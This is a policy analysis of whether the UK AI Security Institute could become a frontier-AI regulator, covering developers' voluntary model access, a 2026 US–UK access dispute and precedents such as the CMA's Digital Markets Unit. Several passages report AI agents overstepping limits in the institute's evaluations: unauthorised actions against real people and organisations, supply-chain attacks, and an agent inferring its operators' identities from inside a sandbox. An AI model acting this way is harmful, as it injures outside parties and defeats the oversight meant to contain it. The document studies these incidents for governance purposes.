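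Investigation overlaps with testing more than might be expected. During one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its evaluations and published a study of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. The institute can therefore reconstruct what a model did and look for the cause, but here it was investigating its own test with its own records. To find out what a company's managers knew about a dangerous model, a regulator would have to obtain documents and question people who might not want to answer.

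The institute has no comparable experience of appeals or enforcement, because it makes no binding decisions and has never had to choose or defend a penalty. DSIT notes that under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue. A company facing a fine that large will contest the regulator's procedure as well as its science.

The table below sorts the institute's assets by how readily a regulator could use them. The classification is a judgement and assumes that the staff agree to move.

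| What a regulator needs | What the UK institute has | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specialists | More than 100, with experience of many frontier models | Direct |
| Testing software | Inspect and related tools | Direct |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Suites for cyber, chemical, biological and other risks | Direct for screening models, after adaptation for legal decisions |
| Legal thresholds | Work on international red lines and technical standards | After adaptation |
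| Evidence for a court | Transcripts, scores and statistical methods | After adaptation |
| Investigation | Analysis of model behaviour and of its own incident | After adaptation for models, absent for companies |
| Rulemaking procedure | Technical advice only | Absent |
| Appeals | No binding decisions to appeal against | Absent |
| Enforcement | No powers and no cases | Absent |

The skills the advisory institute lacks are easier to find than those it has, so the option argument is stronger than it looks from the table. Britain has many lawyers, investigators and officials experienced in making and enforcing rules, but far fewer people who can test a frontier model. The Tony Blair Institute observed that many existing regulators lack technical expertise in AI, which is the advisory institute's strength. Existing regulators and the advisory institute could together supply most of what a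 new regulator needs.

Testers and lawyers would still need to learn to work together. The lawyers have to know which results would survive a legal challenge, and the testers have to know what the lawyers need before they run a test. The institute could start without new powers, for example by working out with Ofcom's lawyers whether a past evaluation would have justified a ban. Until it does, the claim that the institute builds "what a regulator needs" is true only of the technical half of the job.

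### Changes of name and purpose

Ministers control what an advisory institute works on, so its staff and test methods can become less suited to a future regulator's needs even if nobody leaves. The UK institute raised that concern when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary at the time, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work more closely with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

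The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. It warned that these systems carry significant risks, including to national security. If that reading were right, a future regulator might inherit a team used to helping the state deploy AI rather than restraining the companies that build it.

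The institute's later output only partly supports this worry. It still publishes on subjects well outside defence, including whether chatbots misinform voters, whether models flatter users and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Its listed research areas still include alignment, human influence and societal resilience. Cyber work is prominent, but it was already among the institute's main subjects in 2024. The renaming seems to have changed the institute's partners and public justification more than its methods.

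The American institute changed more sharply. The Department of Commerce set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. In April 2024 the institute agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. By the end of that year the two had jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

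In June 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new remit included protecting American technology from burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The centre kept testing models, and in July 2026 it published a joint assessment with the UK institute of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models. In late 2026 CAISI was still an advisory body, and the White House wanted American agencies to see new models before British testers did.

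This mostly supports the second premise. A government hostile to AI regulation kept an institute founded by its predecessor, and the institute's partnership with the British survived. This suggests that different kinds of governments find testing useful enough for it to outlast a change of policy, though it does not show that the same people stayed.

CAISI's example is less encouraging for anyone who sees an institute as a future regulator. The ability to compare Chinese and American models would help a regulator, but the US government wanted it partly to compete with China and resist foreign rules. An institute without a statutory basis has no legal duty to prepare for regulation, and its staff will become good at whatever ministers ask them to do.

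### Whether testing skills go stale

Even a well-funded institute with a steady purpose has to keep up with rapid progress in AI. In early 2024, models could complete just over 10% of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By December 2025, when the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they could complete 50% on average, and performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a test written two years ago was designed for models with an eighth of today's ability. Once most models pass a test, a regulator can no longer use it to identify which of them are dangerous.

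Test methods become outdated along with the questions. The automated question sets that the institute used in 2024 are of little use for assessing an agent that can work for hours on a simulated network. The test environment can become inadequate too. In April 2026 the institute reported that an AI agent running in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the organisation's research. After the incident in which agents acted against real targets, the institute had to rebuild some of its security, and it said in October that work remained. A regulator that took over an old testing system could therefore find it unsafe as well as uninformative.

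A team that keeps working keeps its skills current, as the institute's record shows. It moved from question sets to cyber ranges, then to simulations of how a model behaves when nobody has told it to attack. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in such simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The staff who wrote the 2024 tests probably learned a good deal about what makes a test fail, and this knowledge stays useful for longer than the tests themselves.

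If one government neglected its institute, international cooperation would preserve some of the test methods elsewhere. The network of national institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices.

The reply does mean that the state is paying for continuing work, rather than for a set of methods it can build once and use whenever it decides to regulate. The government has to keep funding the institute, at £66 million a year in the British case, and the institute's testers need continued access to the newest models, which developers grant voluntarily. A regulator that started work two years after the institute closed would inherit only free software and contact details for some former staff.

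Practice at testing does not keep other skills current either. The institute's specialists get better at finding dangerous behaviour with each new model, but no one there practises proving a breach or defending a penalty on appeal. Even after ten years of advisory work, a regulator built from the institute would start with no experience of contested cases.

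## Access to models that rests on developers' goodwill

An advisory institute depends on developers choosing to share their unreleased models for testing. If they cooperate only because the institute cannot fine them, a regulator that took over the institute's contacts could still lose access to the models.

### What developers share and what they can refuse

In pre-deployment testing, a developer lets the institute examine a model before releasing it, which leaves time to fix what the testers find. The developer also decides which version the testers get. Models on general release have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. When a model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed it. Unless the model's weights are public, only the developer can supply a version without the safeguards.

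Anthropic supplied the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with a version of Mythos 5 that had fewer restrictions than its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute tested the model with a live internet connection and without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on its general-release models. During these tests, AI agents acted against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs. The institute reported this in August 2026, and Anthropic published its own analysis of the transcripts in October.

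A regulator with full powers could have demanded the same version of the model, but it might have received less help afterwards, because a company that expects a penalty has good reason to send every answer through its lawyers. Anthropic faced no penalty and published an unflattering account of its own product.

Voluntary access has produced useful results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-deployment evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that the institute also found two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. But a developer can legally refuse any part of the arrangement. It can withhold a model, hand it over too late for thorough testing, leave the safeguards on during testing, or release the model without acting on the findings.

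### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

The American government began deciding who could use the newest models some months before it turned to the UK institute. In June 2026 it temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The Commerce Department was worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards. By July the administration was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

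On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and gave it only to approved American organisations. It did not submit the model to the UK institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including international ones. OpenAI did let the institute test its new Astra model, which it released on 3 September. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

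More models followed on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them.

The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. If that is right, British access already depended on American approval before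 the dispute became public. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and OpenAI declined to comment.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This was 17 days after Politico's report. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched without British testing 40 days before the reversal.

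Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI may have been as willing to cooperate with the institute in late September as they were in August. But the institute's access also requires a foreign government's consent, and a regulator that took over its relationships with the companies would need that consent too.

The quick reversal gives some support to the option argument's second premise, that an institute's assets last, but the support is weaker because interruptions do not come at random. American officials are most likely to withhold a model when its abilities alarm them, and British ministers most need advice on those models. The institute could have access for most of the year and still lack it when the government had to decide whether to regulate.

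Less access to models could change the decision in the worked example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the state's readiness is 0.9 if its testers have examined the newest models and 0.5 if they have not. If they have examined them in 80% of cases when the need to regulate appears, average readiness is 0.82. With willingness at 0.8, q is then about 0.66, barely above the 0.65 at which waiting beats a repealable law. If the testers had access in only 70% of cases, q would be about 0.62, and it would be better to pass the law now.

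A statutory power to demand models would have solved only part of the problem. A company with a legal duty in Britain could have cited that duty in response to an informal White House request. But a formal export ban like the one in June would have forced the company to break one country's law or the other's, and an American company would probably have obeyed its own government.

### Whether a law would cost Britain its access

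In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, which Constantin reports, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and, as a result, "lost access to the frontier models". He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and said that no country could pass such a law on its own. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that dealing with the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. In his view, a country that has rules but no developers to apply them to is no better off than one that has the developers but leaves them unregulated.

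Reynolds was talking about the country's access to the models, which businesses and public services use. The Guardian reported the same day, in an article Constantin cites, that officials had a narrower fear. They thought the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Either loss could happen without the other. A developer might sell a model in Britain from the day of its American launch but no longer let British testers see it first, or it might keep cooperating with the testers but delay the British release.

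If the officials' fear is justified, regulating would destroy part of what the government had preserved by keeping the option open. The government would keep its specialists and software under the new law, but it might lose developers' goodwill. The loss would be smaller if the law replaced voluntary access with a right to test. Parliament could require developers to hand over models early and with the safeguards off, but it would find it much harder to compel the informal help that lets testers make sense of a strange result. One proposal is to give the new powers to a separate regulator and keep the institute advisory.

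Suppose, in the worked example, that lost access costs society 10 in every period when a law is in force. The repealable law would then cost 32.5 instead of 19.5. Waiting, and then certainly regulating if the risk proved serious, would cost 13.5 instead of 10.5. So if Reynolds is right, the case for waiting is stronger, but it still assumes that the government will regulate if the risk proves serious. When the risk is serious, a second-period law costs 15 and prevents harm of 100, so regulating would be a mistake only if the lost access cost more than 85.

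If the fear of losing access rules out a law now, it could do so next year too, because companies could threaten to leave just as easily then. Reynolds's remarks suggest this might change if several countries legislated together, which Britain can encourage but cannot bring about alone. The government has not formally ruled out acting. In a letter of 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

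The government's own conduct is also hard to reconcile with the argument. In October it had proposed compulsory inspection and testing in its cyber security clause, so ministers apparently thought that companies would tolerate some compulsion. Smith criticised the clause by pointing out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, much the same objection that Reynolds later raised to a testing duty.

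### Selling AI in Britain

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain can make testing a condition of sale even if it doesn't control the foreign company, which then has to decide whether its British customers are worth the trouble. If the company already takes the test voluntarily, the extra trouble might be small, and it would mainly be giving up its freedom to refuse.

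The reply works less well for models that nobody sells in Britain. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a condition of sale would not have applied to it. A condition of sale may also come too late for some of the dangers that worry Byrne. On 30 November he asked the prime minister about companies using AI to improve AI without human involvement (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A developer can do that internally long before it has anything to sell.

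*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, examines how often regulation keeps models out of a market. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared each release in the EU and UK with the American one, and used public sources to judge the likeliest reason for any delay. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

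The researchers counted 68 cases of delay or non-release. That is close to the sum of 11% of 375 (about 41) and 7% of 375 (about 26), so they seem to have counted a model twice if its developer held it back from both markets. They tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others appeared to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or an unfinished product.

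These findings partly support Reynolds, because they suggest that companies hold products back when the law makes a launch risky. But the law in question was mainly data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. Figueiredo (2026) emphasises in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* that the researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. Companies may react quite differently to a duty to let officials test a finished model, because it does not raise doubts, as data protection rules can, about whether they were allowed to build the model as they did.

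The study also provides limited evidence of why companies held models back. The researchers inferred motives from public sources, and a company whose product is late may prefer to blame a regulator. The percentages also don't show how much customers lost, because they count minor and major models equally. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a widely used index of capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on it from the same day as American developers. Meta held back about 26% of its releases from the EU, far above the average for all four companies, so its choices heavily affect the totals.

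Comparing the EU with the UK is more informative, because their data protection laws are broadly similar. The researchers think the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Delays in both places generally fell over time, perhaps in part because the rules became clearer. If so, access depends on how a regulator behaves as well as on whether a law exists, and a British regulator might deter fewer companies if having an institute first had given it experienced technical staff.

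The best available test of binding AI rules is the EU after August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from the EU or UK. This is reassuring, but the study's data ended before August 2026, when the EU could begin enforcing those duties, and companies may behave differently once they can be fined.

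Smith cited the 7% figure as evidence that regulatory friction already delays British access to frontier models. The figure does not show how much delay a new AI law would add, since Britain had no such law during the period, and it includes cases with other causes. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, said more modestly that policymakers should consider such delays as one factor when they design AI rules (quoted in Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

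The study covers the release of products, so it cannot show whether the officials' fear about early access for testers is justified. In September, British testers were shut out even though Britain had no binding law on frontier AI and no regulator for it, as Reynolds would prefer. The GovAI researchers had suggested in June that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Britain cannot avoid that barrier by holding back from legislation.

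Requirements on AI developers are also becoming more common. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph reported the reversal, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A company already reporting these incidents in Washington would have little extra to do if Britain required the same reports, so a British duty would give it little reason to leave.

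Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and should do more work that does not depend on it. They suggest that it research ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do, and help set requirements for the private firms that test AI. A regulator could take over such work even if developers stopped cooperating.

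## Ways a regulator can inherit from an advisory body

A regulator that cannot rely on developers' goodwill has more need of whatever else an advisory body can pass on. How much it inherits depends on whether a law passes and what then happens to the advisory body. In a conversion, parliament gives powers to the advisory body or to the organisation it belongs to. In a replacement, parliament creates a new regulator and the advisory body closes. Under support, the advisory body keeps advising while another organisation enforces the law. In a lapse, the government promises a law but never passes it, so there is no regulator to inherit anything.

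Governments have tried all four, though mostly in fields other than frontier AI, where the institutes are still young.

### Conversion: the UK's Digital Markets Unit

In November 2020 the UK government announced new rules for the most powerful digital companies. A regulator would decide which companies had "strategic market status" and could then set rules for their conduct. The status requires entrenched market power in a digital activity such as online search. The regulator needed an act of parliament to get these powers. In April 2021, before parliament had passed one, the government opened a Digital Markets Unit inside the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator.

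From the start, the government intended the unit to become a regulator. Its terms of reference, the UK government's *Digital Markets Unit (non-statutory)* (2021), begin by stating that the government intends to set up a statutory body. Ministers asked the unit to build teams, draft guidance, gather evidence, advise them on how the regime should work, and develop relationships with companies, academics and other regulators. In the government's launch announcement, Andrea Coscelli, then the CMA's chief executive, described what the unit would do "when given the powers it needs".

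The unit began hiring long before it received its powers. The CMA had money for 55 to 60 staff in the unit's first year and had filled about half the posts by that spring, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* (2021). Ministers had promised to legislate "as soon as parliamentary time allows", but the act did not receive Royal Assent, the last step in making a law, until May 2024. The regime came into force on 1 January 2025 (CMA, 2025), by which time the unit had waited three years and nine months.

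Six days later, Will Hayter, who led it, described its preparations to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. In *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), he sorts them into tools, structures, knowledge and people. The tools were the act and the guidance on applying it. The structures included a committee to take decisions and agreements with other regulators. Building knowledge had taken the most staff over the years, and drew on the CMA's earlier studies and cases on digital advertising, mobile phones and AI models. The people included a group of about 100 data scientists, engineers, behavioural scientists and business analysts, which the CMA had been building since 2019.

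This preparation seems to have saved time. The CMA published its final guidance before the powers took effect, its board approved the first subjects for investigation on 6 January, and it expected to open two investigations that month. The regime was working seven months after Royal Assent. Ofcom took about 17 months to get from the Online Safety Act to its first codes on illegal content, but the comparison is rough because Ofcom's rules cover far more companies.

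Some of the knowledge was old by the time anyone could use it. When a peer pressed Hayter to say how much harm the big companies were doing, he cited a CMA estimate of £2.4 billion in excess profits and pointed out that the data came from 2018–19. A figure like that can still help a competition regulator choose what to investigate, but AI tests go out of date faster. If models' performance doubles every eight months, as it has on some of the AI Security Institute's measures, it grows about fifty-fold over a wait as long as the unit's.

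Conversion would also be harder for the AI Security Institute than this case suggests. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* gives the CMA as a whole the power to designate companies, and the CMA already had lawyers, economists and investigators who enforced competition law. Google had also given the CMA binding commitments, under an older act, about changes to online advertising technology, and the CMA used that work to try out methods of consultation and testing that it wanted for the new regime. Even so, Hayter said, the data specialists and the lawyers had needed time to learn to work together. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and it has no enforcement lawyers alongside it and no older powers to practise with.

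By March 2026 the unit had shrunk by 16% since gaining its powers, according to figures released under freedom of information law and reported in *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk since getting powers* (Menon, 2026). Sarah Cardell, Coscelli's successor, warned at the Lords hearing that people who worked on the regime in its first year would be "gold dust" to other employers, but competition from those employers may not be the main reason for the decline. In a committee transcript published by UK Parliament, a questioner blames a budgeting error for a 10% cut in staff across the CMA and adds that only about a quarter of its employees wanted to stay for another three years.

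Some of the unit's experience moved into the authority's leadership instead. Cardell ran the unit before she became the authority's chief executive, as she mentions in another transcript from UK Parliament. A chief executive who worked in the advisory phase can protect the new work from older parts of the organisation, which may matter as much as keeping any particular specialist.

### Replacement: genetic engineering in Australia

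Australia oversaw genetic engineering through advice for well over a decade before regulating it by law. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee, which began work in 1987, reviewed proposals for laboratory experiments and for releasing modified organisms into the environment. It had no statutory powers. Universities and companies followed its guidelines voluntarily, although researchers who ignored them risked losing public funding. Each institution ran its own biosafety committee, which handled routine work and sent riskier proposals to the national committee.

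The government had not committed itself to a law when it founded the committee. In 1999 it set up an Interim Office of the Gene Technology Regulator in the health department to prepare legislation, while the committee kept reviewing proposals. The Gene Technology Act 2000 took effect on 21 June 2001. It created a Gene Technology Regulator who can license work with modified organisms, inspect laboratories and enforce the rules. The interim office became the regulator's permanent office, and a new statutory technical advisory committee replaced the old committee.

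The regulator inherited the system of institutional biosafety committees, so it dealt with the same institutions through people who already knew the work. It also inherited decisions, since the act's transitional rules treated work as licensed for up to two years if the old committee had advised that it could proceed. This meant the regulator did not have to reassess everything at once.

The AI Security Institute could not hand over anything similar. The Australian committee told applicants whether they should go ahead, so its advice was effectively a licensing decision, and parliament could make it legally binding with one clause. The British institute gives no such verdicts. That may be sensible given how much its tests can miss, but it leaves no past decisions for a regulator to adopt. The institute could start a record by privately noting, for each model, whether it would have advised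 release and on what conditions.

The interim office is also worth copying. The government hired other people to draft licences and penalties there and gave them about two years, so the scientists did not have to learn to do it. Australia, which proposed an AI regulator in November 2026, has its own precedent for setting one up this way.

The comparison has a limit. The committee's applicants were mostly Australian institutions, many of which depended on public money. Frontier AI developers are mostly American and Chinese, and don't need British or Australian grants.

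### Support: South Korea's AI safety institute

South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 inside a government-funded research centre, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The National Assembly was already considering an AI bill, which it passed the following month as the AI Basic Act. The act came into force on 22 January 2026, 14 months after the institute opened.

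The act provides for an AI safety institute but gives enforcement powers to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which can investigate companies, order them to correct breaches and fine them up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The institute studies risks and develops ways to test for them. It is established in law but has no statutory powers, an arrangement the Tony Blair Institute recommended for Britain.

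Support makes the option argument depend much less on its third premise, that a regulator can take over the institute's assets, because the specialists never have to move. They keep their jobs, software and contacts, and send only their findings to the enforcer. The enforcer must still be able to understand those findings, and the institute must have time to answer the enforcer's questions as well as do its own research.

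It is too early to tell from the Korean case how well this works. The ministry said it would impose no fines for at least a year after the act took effect, so no dispute over a penalty could test the arrangement before 2027. The maximum fine of $20,000 is also trivial for a large developer. A company may well stay open with an institute when it risks only that fine, and become much more guarded when it faces a ban. The adviser and the enforcer are not very far apart either, since the ministry that enforces the act also launched the institute.

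The short wait is weak evidence about the institute's influence, because legislators had been working on the bill before the institute existed and passed it before they could have learned much from the institute.

### Lapse: the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The UK government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to encourage responsible uses of AI in the public and private sectors (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). That year it also promised to put the centre on a statutory footing, but the legislation never followed. By 2024 the centre had become a government team called the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

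No regulator inherited the centre's staff or methods, but a version of its 2021 plan for a private industry that would check AI systems on behalf of their users remains part of government policy. The Tony Blair Institute argues that the centre was less effective because it never became independent, and warned in 2024 against repeating the mistake with the AI institute. Its argument includes little evidence about what an independent centre would have achieved, but it is hard to dispute that ministers who control a body can rename it and fold it into a department whenever they like.

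A promise of legislation does not guarantee that a law will pass. The Digital Markets Unit and the data ethics centre both had one, but only the unit got its law. The most likely explanation is that people outside government had more to gain from the unit's law. It was supposed to give the unit specific powers to deal with specific companies, so smaller businesses that depended on those companies had a reason to keep asking for it. A statutory footing would have made the centre more secure without giving anyone outside it a new right or protection, so few people lost anything when ministers put it off. Ritchie and colleagues also describe a long-standing official preference in those years for leaving AI to existing regulators. An independent centre had no obvious place in that plan. This explanation is inferred from only two cases, which also differed in other ways, including the strength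 of their parent organisations.

| Outcome | Case | Law promised at the start? | Wait for binding powers | What passed to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Digital Markets Unit, UK | Yes | 3 years 9 months | Staff, knowledge of the market, guidance, contacts |
| Replacement | Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee, Australia | No | About 14 years, the last two with an interim office | Methods, biosafety committees, past approvals |
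| Support | AI safety institute, South Korea | Bill already before the assembly | 14 months | Findings and advice, while staff stay where they are |
| Lapse | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, UK | Yes, for a statutory footing | No powers came | Nothing |

These four cases were picked to illustrate four outcomes, so they cannot show how common each outcome is. They do suggest that a regulator inherits more when the government has told officials to prepare for a particular law. Officials in both the Digital Markets Unit and the Australian interim office had that instruction, and they wrote guidance or licensing rules as part of their job. Nobody has given the AI Security Institute the same instruction. Ministers could do so at any time without an act of parliament, and it would probably help a future regulator more than spending the same money on extra tests.

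### What people propose for the UK institute

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes converting the institute into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train any model using more than 10^25 computing operations in total. A data centre capable of more than 10^17 operations a second would need a second kind, and would have to track its hardware and verify its customers' identities. The third kind would cover applications built on a licensed model, and approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut a model down.

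The institute's staff have little experience of most of this. The data centre threshold is especially demanding because it would cover many modest facilities that could never train a frontier model on their own in a useful time. It is roughly the peak output of a hundred Nvidia H100s, a chip first sold in 2022, and a data centre of that size would need about three years at full speed to reach the training threshold. Inspecting these facilities would be a job for auditors and licensing officers. Conversion on these terms would keep the institute's specialists but put them in a much larger organisation doing different work.

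ControlAI would also forbid AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter in which the institute wrote that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models" (transcribed by Byrne). The newly converted regulator would therefore have to begin by ordering its main collaborators to stop something they already rely on. That order might be right, but it would severely test whether the relationships could survive the conversion.

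The group says the government has already promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. But a statutory body need not be a regulator, and treating it as one again confuses a body's legal footing with its powers.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee leans towards having the institute support a regulator. Its inquiry opened on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by representatives of those two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally by the institute and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In its report five weeks later, the committee asked the government to protect the institute's access to talent and the cooperation it receives, but insisted that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society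 accepts. The committee also wants to close the gap in powers to restrict or halt deployment, so its reasoning points to an enforcer that can stop a release, with the institute as its technical adviser.

The committee thinks one kind of law will not be enough, and suggests combining targeted rules, a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Regulators, police and courts would share enforcement, and all of them might need someone who understands a model. One institute could advise them all, but if it became the enforcer of one law, it would have less time to advise the other bodies and perhaps less credibility with them.

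Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants a different kind of regulator. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it complains that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but nobody coordinates them. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the entire AI supply chain. The committee's main concerns are discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI systems. Such a body could use some of the AI institute's methods, but its core staff would have to come from elsewhere.

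Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the development of the most advanced AI. The law would set the result a company must achieve, such as preventing a novice from getting help with a biological weapon, and let the company decide how. Such rules outlast any particular test, but they leave more to the regulator's judgement, because it has to decide whether an unfamiliar safeguard is good enough. That takes more experts than checking whether companies have run a prescribed test, so the proposal makes the institute's staff more valuable to whoever enforces it.

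The same paper describes a route that none of these plans takes. In 2019 the government proposed a new regulator for online harms, but then gave the powers to Ofcom. It could likewise give powers over frontier AI to an existing regulator, and the institute's staff would then either advise that regulator or move to it. The principles Burnham set out in the session on 30 November include independent verification of how developers manage risks, perhaps by experts working inside the companies. He did not say who would act on the experts' findings.

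### Continuity, candour and independence

The usual argument for conversion is that it keeps the staff together. The specialists know the models and one another, and a new regulator would have to recruit them one by one. This is a good reason to prefer conversion to replacement, at least in a field with so few experts, but a weak reason to prefer it to support, since support lets the specialists stay where they are.

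Conversion does bring the people who test models closer to the people who decide what to do about them. A tester who thinks a result looks odd can tell a colleague who is about to sign an order. Under support, the tester has to raise the same doubt in a formal report to another organisation, whose officials may miss its significance or treat it as an excuse to delay. This could make a large difference when a company plans to release a model within days.

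The case against converting an advisory institute into a regulator is that companies might become less candid with it, a concern raised by the Tony Blair Institute. Its paper compares the AI institute to the National Physical Laboratory, which measures but does not police. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though its editors note that contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. These companies are well placed to know what would make them less candid, but they also have an interest in keeping experts on their models out of a body that could fine them.

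But the Tony Blair Institute's own plan would put much of that candour at risk. Under the plan, the AI institute would monitor whether companies keep their commitments and report publicly on it, and ministers could then impose penalties "based on evidence provided by AISI". If a developer's frank answers to the institute can be used to support a fine, its lawyers will advise against giving them, whether or not the institute itself imposes the fine.

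How candid companies are with the institute depends more on what the law lets it pass on than on where its staff sit. Parliament could bar the enforcer from using anything a company volunteered to the institute, and give the enforcer its own power to demand models and documents. Companies could then talk freely during voluntary tests, as they do now. But the enforcer would have to repeat tests to obtain evidence it could use, which would be expensive, and few people in the country can run them. In an emergency, the institute might also know of a serious danger that the enforcer could not yet act on. An exception for imminent harm would deal with the worst cases, but it would make companies a little more careful about what they say.

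The CMA's experience suggests that a regulator can become reluctant to use its powers, as well as lose its informants. Hayter told the Lords that he wanted to work collaboratively with the large technology companies but keep substantial fines in reserve. He named "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, as a risk, and proposed to guard against it by also hearing from competitors, customers and consumer groups. The questioner in the later parliamentary transcript complained that the CMA had then accepted non-binding commitments from Google and Apple over their mobile ecosystems instead of imposing binding ones, and had delayed remedies for news publishers by a year. That is a critic's account, and a voluntary agreement can sometimes bring a quicker result than an order. Still, an AI regulator that needed early access to models would have an even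 stronger reason to be lenient with the companies that supplied them.

Ministers, as well as companies, can undermine scientific independence. The CMA has a statutory footing and powers, yet it needed the business secretary's approval for its guidance, and in January 2025 the government replaced its chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. Giving the AI institute powers would not by itself protect its scientists from such pressure, and would give ministers more reason to apply it, because an order to halt a popular product does more political damage than a technical paper.

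Converting the institute into a regulator would make it much harder for its scientists to publish the weaknesses of their tests, as they do now. Once the regulator had banned a model because of a test result, its staff would have a stake in defending the test, and the company could cite in its appeal any paper they published showing that the method was unsound.

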